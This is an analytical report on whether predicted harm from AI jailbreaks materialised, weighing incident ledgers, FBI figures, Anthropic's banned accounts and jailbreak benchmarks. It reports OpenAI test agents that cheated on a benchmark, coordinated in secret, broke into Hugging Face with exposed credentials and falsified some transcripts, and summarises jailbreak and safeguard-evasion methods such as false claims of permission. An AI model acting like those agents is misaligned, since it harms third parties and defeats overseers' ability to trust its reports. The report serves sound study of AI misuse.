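On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of agents had crossed a significant threshold. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Google's analysts added that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave many traces.

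An attack described as "fully automated" may still have had people in charge. Mancini (2026) explained in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several steps of an attack with at least one human operator involved. In the cases that Anthropic described, people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. Automation also isn't evidence of a jailbreak, since an agent can run just as well on a model that never refuses. The exploit_agent attack therefore doesn't add to either total.

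In August, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations, and in September it documented break-ins at 25 companies and the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records, according to Claims Journal. In October, an attacker's AI model got into the accounts of 1.4% of the users of OpenCode, a coding platform, and some of them lost as much as $1,700 (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). These reports are further evidence of a wave of attacks using AI, but they add no evidence about the part jailbreaks played in it.

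In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was one of the year's most famous break-ins, and no criminal was behind it. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, as Talos noted, so the break-in didn't require a jailbreak.

### The argument that AI's part is overstated

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said the attacks mainly exploit problems that nobody has fixed, rather than using "groundbreaking methods". Anthropic agreed that the methods in its own cases were familiar ones, such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices without the latest updates. The telecom attacker reportedly found patient records behind a default password. If these accounts are right, much of the damage was due to poor security, and a competent person could have done what the agents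 did.

Talos's logs also give some support to the sceptics. Novices who relied on AI got software that worked but that they could hardly improve or repair, while skilled attackers got far more out of the same tools. One attacker took over other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once, to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker used AI throughout the servers, but nothing in the conversations links it to the mining software. Someone could easily report this as an AI attack, though AI may have had little to do with the crime.

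Some of the strongest claims also come from companies that sell security products. Google used its November announcement to promote its AI security products, and NorForge sells security for AI systems. This is a good reason to be wary of phrases such as "the era of autonomous attacks". There is less reason to doubt the website campaign, because Reuters reviewed the records itself and several victims confirmed that something had happened.

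The sceptics are right about the methods, but the lower cost matters more. If a person could also break into one of those shops in 23 hours, paying them $20 an hour would cost $460, about nine times what the agents cost, and the hacker would have to find someone willing to do it. Few criminals would spend that on a site that holds only product support information. At $50 each, they can attack a thousand such sites and see what they find. Anthropic makes the same point about costs, although it adds that people directed every step of some of the most serious break-ins it found.

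It is harder to say how common these attacks are. Fagerland, Malbear and Talos all relied on records that attackers had left exposed. This evidence leaves out more careful attackers, who are probably also better at hacking.

### Evaded, absent or never tested

The table sorts the main break-ins by what happened to the safeguards. "No known refusal" covers cases where the model may have agreed at once or the attacker may have used an unreported trick.

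| Case | Model | Safeguards | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| European telecom | DeepSeek Flash | Evaded, with a jailbreak prompt | Both totals |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Claude | Evaded, by hiding behind stolen keys | Broad total |
| AI vendor's evaluation system | Not named | Evaded, with planted instructions | Broad total |
| Hephaestus toolkit | Not named | Evaded, by dividing the work and wording it mildly | Neither; authorisation unclear |
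| Telegram apps | An uncensored model, after another refused | Absent | Broad total |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's models | Absent, because OpenAI had relaxed them | Neither |
| More than 100 companies' websites | DeepSeek and Claude Code | No known refusal | Neither |
| Russian spies, ShinyHunters affiliates and Chinese-speaking hackers | Claude | No known refusal | Neither |
| French-speaking password thief | Not named | No known refusal | Neither |

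The biggest thefts are in the last group, so the totals could be far too low. Three more cases might count toward both totals if Anthropic published the conversations and they showed that the attackers had lied to Claude, but the cases would count toward neither if Claude had simply agreed.

Attackers may also need jailbreaks less and less. In 2025, open-weight models probably weren't good enough to replace Claude in an espionage campaign. By October 2026, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that attackers could use similarly capable, cheaper open models, though these were perhaps harder to set up. Someone who jailbreaks a commercial model can then often get much the same help from an open model, so it is harder to show that the jailbreak made a difference.

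Stricter safeguards can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face discovered the July break-in, it first asked a closed commercial model for help with its defence. The model's safeguards blocked the request, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from China.

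## What the incident counts show

Accounts of individual break-ins can't show how fast AI-assisted attacks are increasing. The best attempt at a count is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list that the security writer Daniel Miessler announced in November 2026. By November 17 it included 289 attacks since the start of 2023.

| Year | Attacks listed | AI did attack work itself | AI only assisted a person |
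|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 67 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 98 |

The number of incidents in Miessler's ledger more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, with six weeks of 2026 still to go. But the count depends on what people reported, and Miessler built the ledger in a few weeks. He wrote in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

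### What an entry stands for

Each entry covers one operation, whatever its size, so a campaign against more than 100 companies counts the same as a single phone call with a cloned voice. Four of the 27 entries for 2024 are attempts to impersonate the chief executives of LastPass, WPP, Ferrari and Wiz.

The ledger grades 146 entries (51%) as confirmed, 110 (38%) as strong and 33 (11%) as suspected. An entry is confirmed only if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attackers used AI and gives evidence. A strong entry relies on inference, for example from code that looks as if a language model wrote it. The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, so a confirmed entry may have no known victim. For example, the five state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in February 2024 are all graded as confirmed, although the companies did not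 connect any of the groups' requests to a successful attack.

Only 57 entries (20%) have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. One company's decision to publish can therefore change a year's total. OpenAI's disclosures in February and October 2024 account for eight of that year's 27 entries.

All five entries for 2023 involve cloned voices or faces: a fake kidnapping, video-call frauds in the Chinese city of Baotou and the Indian state of Kerala, deepfaked loan applications in Hong Kong, and a phone call with a faked voice to the software company Retool. Judging by their titles, at least ten of the 27 entries for 2024 also involve faked voices or faces. The ledger lists no attack from 2023 in which anyone used a chatbot, jailbroken or not.

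### How many entries record a jailbreak

One way to estimate this is to look for signs of a bypass in the titles of the 51 earliest entries, which run from April 2023 to March 2025. At most one title suggests a jailbreak in the narrow sense. It mentions role-play using stolen access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but the thieves may have wanted the models for role-play rather than used role-play to trick them.

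Two more titles might qualify under the broad reading. One concerns Storm-2139, the network that sold unfiltered access to Microsoft's AI services. The other concerns "fraudulent prompts" sent to an AI agent called aixbt, which could mean someone hijacked it. Of the 51 titles, then, one fits the narrow reading and three fit the broad one. At the same rates, the whole ledger would contain about six narrow cases and 17 broad ones.

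Titles are a crude guide because they rarely mention how an attacker got a model to help. Another estimate starts with the cases that meet all three conditions for jailbreak-enabled harm. Excluding the Taylor Swift images, which weren't a cyberattack, three cases qualify on the narrow reading and eight on the broad one. If the ledger lists them all, the two methods together suggest that 1–2% of its entries record a jailbreak in the narrow sense and 3–6% in the broad sense.

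The true share of attacks that involved a jailbreak is probably much higher. Cisco's Talos researchers found that attackers usually claimed to have permission, a detail that published accounts often leave out. The ledger names the model in only 119 of its 289 entries, and without knowing the model, it is hard to tell whether there was a safeguard to get past. The early titles also date from before AI carried out attacks itself, so they may be a poor guide to 2026.

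### Databases that cover every kind of AI harm

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three databases designed to collect public information about AI harms. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, show how much the number of incidents depends on the method of counting.

The AI Incident Database, which human editors run, held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) came out. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the total at 6,173 reports by May 2026. The number of reports therefore roughly doubled in 20 months, but several reports often describe the same incident. The database also covers car accidents and discrimination by algorithms, so its overall size is weak evidence about hacking.

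The editors' rules also affect the total. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows a campaign to have its own entry alongside entries for the events within it, so one group of attackers can add several incidents. It generally excludes cases in which a built-in safeguard stopped the harm, such as a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By the same logic, a chatbot's refusal to help a criminal would not be recorded, so the database can show that safeguards failed but not how often they work.

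The AI Incident Database has a separate category for issues, but it gave an incident number to a press test that showed how to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards and get weapons instructions. Anyone searching the database for harm from jailbreaks would have to remove such cases by hand.

The OECD's monitor starts from news articles, and AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. The monitor is useful for finding news coverage, but its totals measure how many stories there were. OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) covers a laboratory study in which prompts written as poetry got past the safeguards of 25 models 62% of the time. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) covers another demonstration by researchers. Neither summary mentions a victim. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering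 Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry that covers a year's worth of attackers whom Anthropic banned.

An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. It shows that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, which fits the many deepfakes among Miessler's early entries. MIT cautions that the database relies on submissions, so fraud's growing share could partly reflect what people choose to submit.

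### A break-in with no criminal behind it

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to count because no person intended it. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws on the ExploitGym benchmark. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts.

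OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, another got Hugging Face's servers to run its commands. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

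Some uncertainty remains because Wijk and colleagues concentrated on July 7–13 and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. They wrote, however, that the account notes any important removal. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

The attack involved about 700 AI agents and one victim, and no criminal was involved. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies it as an incident caused by a malfunction and as disruption of critical infrastructure, but notes that no customer data was stolen. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a separate tracker for agents that escape their test environment or act without authorisation. Miessler's ledger covers attacks in which "attackers used AI", which doesn't fit this attack well because the AI itself was the attacker.

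Counting the break-in as one incident makes sense, since it happened once, to one company. But it belongs in a count of accidents with AI agents, not AI-assisted crimes. The warnings of 2023 were mostly about people misusing chatbots, so 700 agents trying to cheat on a test are not evidence that those warnings came true, though they may be evidence of a more serious problem.

### What victims told the FBI

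The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is based on victims' complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center rather than on news reports. It records 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in total, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 2% of complaints and 4% of losses were therefore related to AI.

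Most of the money went to fraudsters rather than hackers:

| Kind of crime | AI-related complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email fraud | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Romance and similar fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Breaches of organisations' data | 60 | $4.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |

The zero for ransomware doesn't mean those attacks cost nothing. The FBI leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. The center's figures also miss any company that goes straight to an FBI field office.

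SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved. The true figure is probably higher, but the FBI's number isn't strictly a minimum, because a complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. Someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading robot" could therefore be in the total even if the fraudster never used AI.

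The center didn't record AI-related complaints as a category before 2025, so its figures can't show a rise. They also don't show how many fraudsters needed a jailbreak. Investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations, and a chatbot might well write friendly messages without a jailbreak.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic is in a better position than victims or journalists because it can see what its users typed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned, chosen because they had enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

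Two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of these users were therefore still using Claude to prepare attacks rather than carry them out, even though 80% used the coding agent Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

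Because the scores are sums, an account can score highly for working malware even if nobody ever used it on a victim. The 23-point rise therefore doesn't measure a rise in successful attacks. Guru and colleagues chose this method to spot dangerous users before they did damage. They also concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The change in what people asked for is more informative. Requests to build malware and other attack tools became 12% less common, while searches for accounts on a target's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. These changes are modest, but they match the shift in Miessler's ledger from preparing attacks towards carrying them out. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the ledger also draws on AI companies' disclosures.

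The study doesn't report how many of the 832 users lied to Claude or got past a refusal. Anthropic could probably estimate this from its own records, and that estimate would be more useful than any public count for judging the predictions about jailbreaks.

### More attacks or more reports

The rise in Miessler's ledger could have several causes besides more attacks. One is that reporting increased. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, other AI companies disclosed worrying events of their own. Some of those events might otherwise have stayed private.

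Incident counts also depend on luck. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security firm SOCRadar found seven exposed servers, linked to two ransomware gangs, that held AI chats and stolen credentials. If the criminals had secured the servers, outsiders might never have known about the chats. Researchers who search for such servers will find more cases, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

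Wider definitions explain less of the rise in the ledger's incident counts, because Miessler compiled all four years in late 2026 and could apply the same rules to each. He may still have found recent reports more easily than old ones.

The spread of AI in ordinary work probably explains more of the increase. A hacker who now asks a chatbot to fix a script might have searched the web for the answer in 2022 and carried out the same attack. Total complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, while the ledger's count nearly tripled. The two counts cover different crimes, but AI use seems to have spread among criminals much faster than crime grew.

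Another measure suggests that the ledger exaggerates the growth. The ledger's count rose by 196% between 2024 and 2025. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks in its 2026 annual report. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to understate the rise.

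The best evidence of a real increase is the change in the kind of attack. Between 2025 and 2026, entries in which AI only assisted a person grew about 1.5-fold, from 67 to 98. Entries in which AI itself did attack work grew about sixfold, from 13 to 79.

If attacks of every kind were twice as likely to be reported in 2026 as in 2025, the 2026 total would have been about 89 at the 2025 reporting rate, slightly more than the 80 in 2025. There would still have been about 40 attacks in which AI did the work, three times as many as in 2025.

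Attacks carried out by AI almost certainly became more common in 2026, though probably by less than the ledger's sixfold rise. Better reporting could explain the whole rise only if these attacks had become about six times as likely to be publicly reported, while other AI-assisted attacks had become only 1.5 times as likely. Some difference is likely, because publishers prefer dramatic stories and agents leave unusually detailed records. But a gap that large is hard to believe, especially since Anthropic saw a similar shift among its own users.

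## Why many of the 2023 predictions missed

In 2023, British analysts correctly thought it unlikely that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, but other predictions missed. Half of BlackBerry's respondents expected a successful attack credited to ChatGPT by January 2024, yet Miessler's ledger lists no attack from 2023 in which anyone used a chatbot. Europol expected chatbots to make crime easier for people with no prior knowledge, but most of the beginners researchers followed got little from them. These predictions seem to have missed mainly because getting a forbidden answer was only a small part of most crimes, and chatbots before 2025 could do little of the rest.

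### How a reliable jailbreak can do little harm

The expected harm from jailbreaks is a product of six factors:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the answer is usable × chance of completing the remaining steps × damage × share due to the model

Each chance applies only to attempts that reached that stage. Damage is the average per completed crime. The share due to the model is the part of that damage that would not have happened without the forbidden help.

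Jailbreak research mostly measures the chance of getting past the safeguards. The invented numbers below show why that isn't enough to predict harm.

| Factor | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the answer is usable | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of completing the remaining steps | 1% | 10% |
| Damage per completed crime | $20,000 | $20,000 |
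| Share due to the model | 10% | 50% |
| Expected harm | $57,000 | $5.7 million |

The chatbot's users jailbreak it 9,500 times, but they get only 2,850 usable answers and complete about 28 crimes. The victims lose $570,000, of which they would have lost $513,000 anyway. The jailbreaks therefore add $57,000 in losses, or $6 per jailbreak.

Jailbreaks of the agent cause a hundred times as much harm as jailbreaks of the chatbot, although the agent's safeguards are no easier to get past. If better safeguards stopped nine in ten of the agent's jailbreaks, the rest would still cause ten times as much harm as the chatbot's.

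The factors affect one another, because criminals make more attempts when a method is profitable. An average also doesn't show how much of the expected harm comes from rare disasters. A tiny chance of an epidemic could account for most of it for years before anyone was hurt.

The usual explanations for the missed predictions imply different dates for the rise in harm, so the timing of the cases can help distinguish between them.

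| Explanation | What it lowers | What should have happened if it were the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models were too weak | Usable answers and completed steps | Harm rises as models improve, even if safeguards improve too |
| Criminals had cheaper methods | Attempts and the share due to the model | Harm rises once AI costs less than the older methods |
| Open-weight models needed no jailbreak | Attempts to jailbreak | AI-assisted crime rises, with few jailbreaks |
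| Safeguards and bans improved | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Harm peaks in 2023, then falls |
| Few people had agents before 2025 | Completed steps | Hacking rises sharply from 2025 |
| Harm went unseen | Only the recorded harm | Evidence from 2023 and 2024 turns up later |
| Warnings prompted defences | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Harm stays low where companies acted on a warning |

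### Models that were too weak

In early 2023, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. The report counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

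The hacking cases fit this timing. The criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested never broke into a real system, but Claude broke into several organisations in 2025, and by 2026 agents needed little supervision.

Image generators were already good enough in January 2024, when the fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread. Hacking took longer, partly because it required more work than posting a forbidden picture. Someone who got a piece of malware still had to find a victim, break in and make money from it.

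### What a jailbroken answer was worth

Many of the answers that researchers counted as successful jailbreaks were useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models. One of their several scoring criteria, a loose one adapted from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper, counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also had another model judge whether the answer was specific and convincing.

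Translating the request into a less common language worked 96.0% of the time by the loose criterion and 2.7% by the stricter one. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers to these translated requests and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The success rate of the automated attack that Zou and colleagues invented fell from 66% to 27% under the stricter criterion.

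An answer can also be specific, convincing and wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each step of an answer against web sources and then checks the order of the steps. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of a sample of answers that had been counted as successful jailbreaks. The true share of invalid answers may be higher, because the software accepted 42.2% of a set of answers that models had apparently falsified on purpose.

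Researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak itself makes a model less capable. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues called such a loss a "jailbreak tax". It might occur because decoding a cipher or playing an elaborate role leaves the model less capacity for answering the question.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that the loss of capability from jailbreaking had nearly disappeared in the strongest model they tested. They tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort lost 7.7%. The best automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. It also got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology requests past the filters on each of three models.

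Both findings can be right, since weaker models lost more, often because they couldn't decode the ciphers. But Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, so these results can only suggest that 2023 chatbots lost at least as much.

The effect of jailbreaks on performance is less clear when a model has to do more than choose an answer. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, Zhu and colleagues found an average performance loss of 40%. But the security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6, reports that government testers found jailbreaks that kept working throughout long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's performance intact.

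This dispute matters less for real crimes than for laboratory attacks. The attackers in Talos's logs mostly lied about having permission and didn't use ciphers. Zhu and colleagues found that role-play and similar tricks reduced the performance of models stronger than Haiku 4.5 by less than 10%. The jailbreak tax may have spoiled some elaborate attacks in 2023 and 2024, but it probably wasn't what held back criminals who told simple lies.

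### Cheaper ways to commit the same crime

Long before ChatGPT, security researchers were asking why so many possible attacks never happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued that most internet users come to no harm, even though many are careless, because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that work on some people are not.

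Their example is a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. Suppose 1% of customers do this, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of them, and it can find the bank username for 1% of those. An attacker then gets into one account for every million customers tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all end up in that one account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

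Thieves who get into a bank account also have to get the money out. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used for only one or two thefts. If mules are scarce, a chatbot that helps thieves steal more passwords won't help them steal much more money.

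Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found the same preference for low-effort methods among people attacking AI systems. They found no real incident in the AI Incident Database in which an attacker had computed gradients, that is, calculated which small changes to an input would fool a model.

The researchers also got data from a security company that uses AI to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the AI was unsure about some 9,000 pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. They argued that attackers will choose the easiest method that works, but conceded that they couldn't prove real attackers never use mathematically calculated attacks.

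Apruzzese and colleagues presented this view in February 2023, five months before Zou and colleagues published jailbreaks calculated in this way. The view has held up well so far. Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks in criminals' logs, and Creo and colleagues found that the jailbreaks in their two million conversations were hardly more complex than ordinary chats.

Beginners on criminal forums also went back to ready-made attack scripts because the scripts were a cheap alternative to AI. That advantage shrank once agents became cheap. Herley distinguishes attacks such as spam, which cost little more when the number of targets doubles, from attacks that take work on every target. Break-ins used to take hours of a person's work per target, but in the 2026 campaign against online shops, agents did that work for a few dollars a site.

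Criminals may not switch to a new method as soon as it becomes cheaper. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that hackers put off using new attacks because developing them has a large initial cost. If that also applies to AI, BlackBerry's respondents were wrong to expect criminals to put ChatGPT to use within a year.

This explanation applies only to attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley excluded attackers with other motives. The 4chan users who competed to make pictures of Taylor Swift, for example, spent weeks on it without earning anything.

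### Open-weight models that need no jailbreak

By mid-2026, criminals on underground forums often preferred models that didn't refuse. ReliaQuest's *AI Is Making Existing Cyberattacks Faster, Cheaper and Harder to Detect* (2026) describes a shift towards uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum members knew these models were less capable than Claude or ChatGPT, but they could run them privately, and no provider could cut them off in the middle of a job. One member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Another wrote that even the smartest model was useless to them without a way around its restrictions.

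ReliaQuest sells security software, and other firms saw less of a shift. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that locally run models still underperformed and that commercial ones remained "the productive choice" even for openly malicious users. For *Dark AI*, the Russian security firm BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use attack tool. The best scripts were well organised, but critical parts didn't work.

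These reports may describe successive stages of the same change. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in late 2025. With that lag, open models would have caught up between January and May 2026 with the Claude of September 2025, which Chinese spies used for their break-ins. The gap may be wider in hacking, though. In July 2026, the institute and its American counterpart found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

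Many criminal services still depend on those closed models. The sellers of one, Xanthorox, claimed to have an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The security firm ThreatDown also traced some of the most active criminal tools to mainstream providers. It found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labeled as having no guardrails.

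Open-weight models are a good explanation for why jailbreaks account for so few of the known cases. The thief who attacked Telegram apps gave up on a model that refused requests and finished the job with an uncensored one. But open-weight models can't explain why there was so little harm of any kind in 2023. WormGPT's maker had an uncensored model that year and customers willing to pay for it, yet nobody has connected it to a victim.

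### Better safeguards and bans

Safeguards improved. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one. Xander Davies, who works there, said in a talk that the earlier model took ten minutes and the later one took seven hours. The institute still jailbroke every system it tested.

The difficulty of jailbreaking a model varies widely around the averages. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others took about five hours. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

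Results from 2026 are similarly uneven. The institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In July, the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to break four leading models reliably, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

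Seven hours of an expert's time would put off most hobbyists but not an intelligence service. The attacker also does this work only once, so a jailbreak that works for 1,000 requests takes about 25 seconds of work per request. Companies can limit this reuse by fixing the weakness or banning the account, but Rapid7 (2026) describes a market in stolen AI accounts and hijacked keys that lets banned users come back.

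The main problem with this explanation is the timing. If safeguards had been the main thing preventing harm, the worst years should have been 2023 and 2024, when safeguards were weakest. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) notes that one stock phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 until July 2024. Little documented harm occurred in those 22 months, while hacking with AI rose steeply after safeguards improved.

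Safeguards may still have limited the harm. Creo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI had updated its models, even though users' messages were as toxic as before. Forum members later complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find. By contrast, Grok lacked effective filters and produced a flood of harmful images.

### Few agents before 2025

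Most crimes have many steps, so a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete about 1% of break-ins without help. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete about 36%.

Agents improved similarly. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Some of the improvement came from the software that connects a model to its tools. In late 2024, the best such software raised success rates on one programming test by almost 40%.

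ReliaQuest's history of criminal AI use, summarised in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026), fits these dates. In 2024, criminals mainly used AI to polish phishing emails and write basic scripts. By mid-2025 they were also buying deepfake services, and in 2026 AI had become more central to their attacks. The extortion and espionage conducted through Claude Code both date from 2025, and the ledger's count of attacks that AI itself carried out grew about sixfold in 2026.

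This explanation is hard to separate from the weakness of earlier models, because agents spread just as models became good enough to run them. Together, the two explanations fit the hacking cases better than any other. They also explain why the British analysts did well, because those analysts considered full automation separately from help with single tasks.

Hidden instructions that hijack AI assistants still have few documented victims, even though agents now have access to people's email and code. Something other than a lack of access must be limiting these attacks. One possibility is that criminals find ordinary phishing easier.

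### Harm that went unseen

Some harm from 2023 and 2024 must be missing from the record. A person who loses money to a well-written scam email can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the police have little reason to find out. This could be a large part of why the predictions about fraud seem to have missed.

This explanation works less well for hacking. Miessler had three years of later reports to search and found no chatbot-assisted attack from 2023. Hackers' exposed files have revealed a good deal since then, but the best-documented discoveries were about break-ins from 2026.

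More harm probably goes unseen now than in 2023. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* warns that attackers now produce most of their malicious code and phishing campaigns in closed environments that defenders can't see into. Flashpoint sells intelligence about such attackers, but its reasoning is sound, because no AI company can monitor a model that runs on a criminal's own computer. If more harm does go unseen now, the true rise since 2023 is steeper than the recorded one.

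### Warnings that prompted defences

A prediction of harm can turn out wrong because people acted on the warning. Amodei's forecast about biological weapons is the most likely example, because Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards at about the time his forecast period began.

The companies seem to have concentrated on the kinds of misuse they had been warned about. A jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other content, a difference Davies attributes to the companies' dedicated investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse. More capable models weren't much safer in general, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

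Warnings had less effect elsewhere. The Swift images showed in early 2024 how people would misuse an image generator, yet X released its photo-editing feature almost two years later without effective limits. People had warned about hackers since ChatGPT's first months, but in 2026 models still accepted hackers' unsupported claims that they had permission.

Even for biological weapons, there is little evidence that the new guardrails prevented an attack. Nobody is known to have carried one out with a chatbot's help in 2023 or 2024, when the guardrails were weaker. If open models were four to eight months behind, they would have reached the general level of Claude Opus 4, the first model to get Anthropic's stricter protections, by about January 2026, and anyone could then have removed their safeguards. No attack is known from the following months either, so the difficulty of laboratory work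 and the rarity of people who want to attempt an attack probably mattered more than the guardrails.

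## How to word and weigh the next warning

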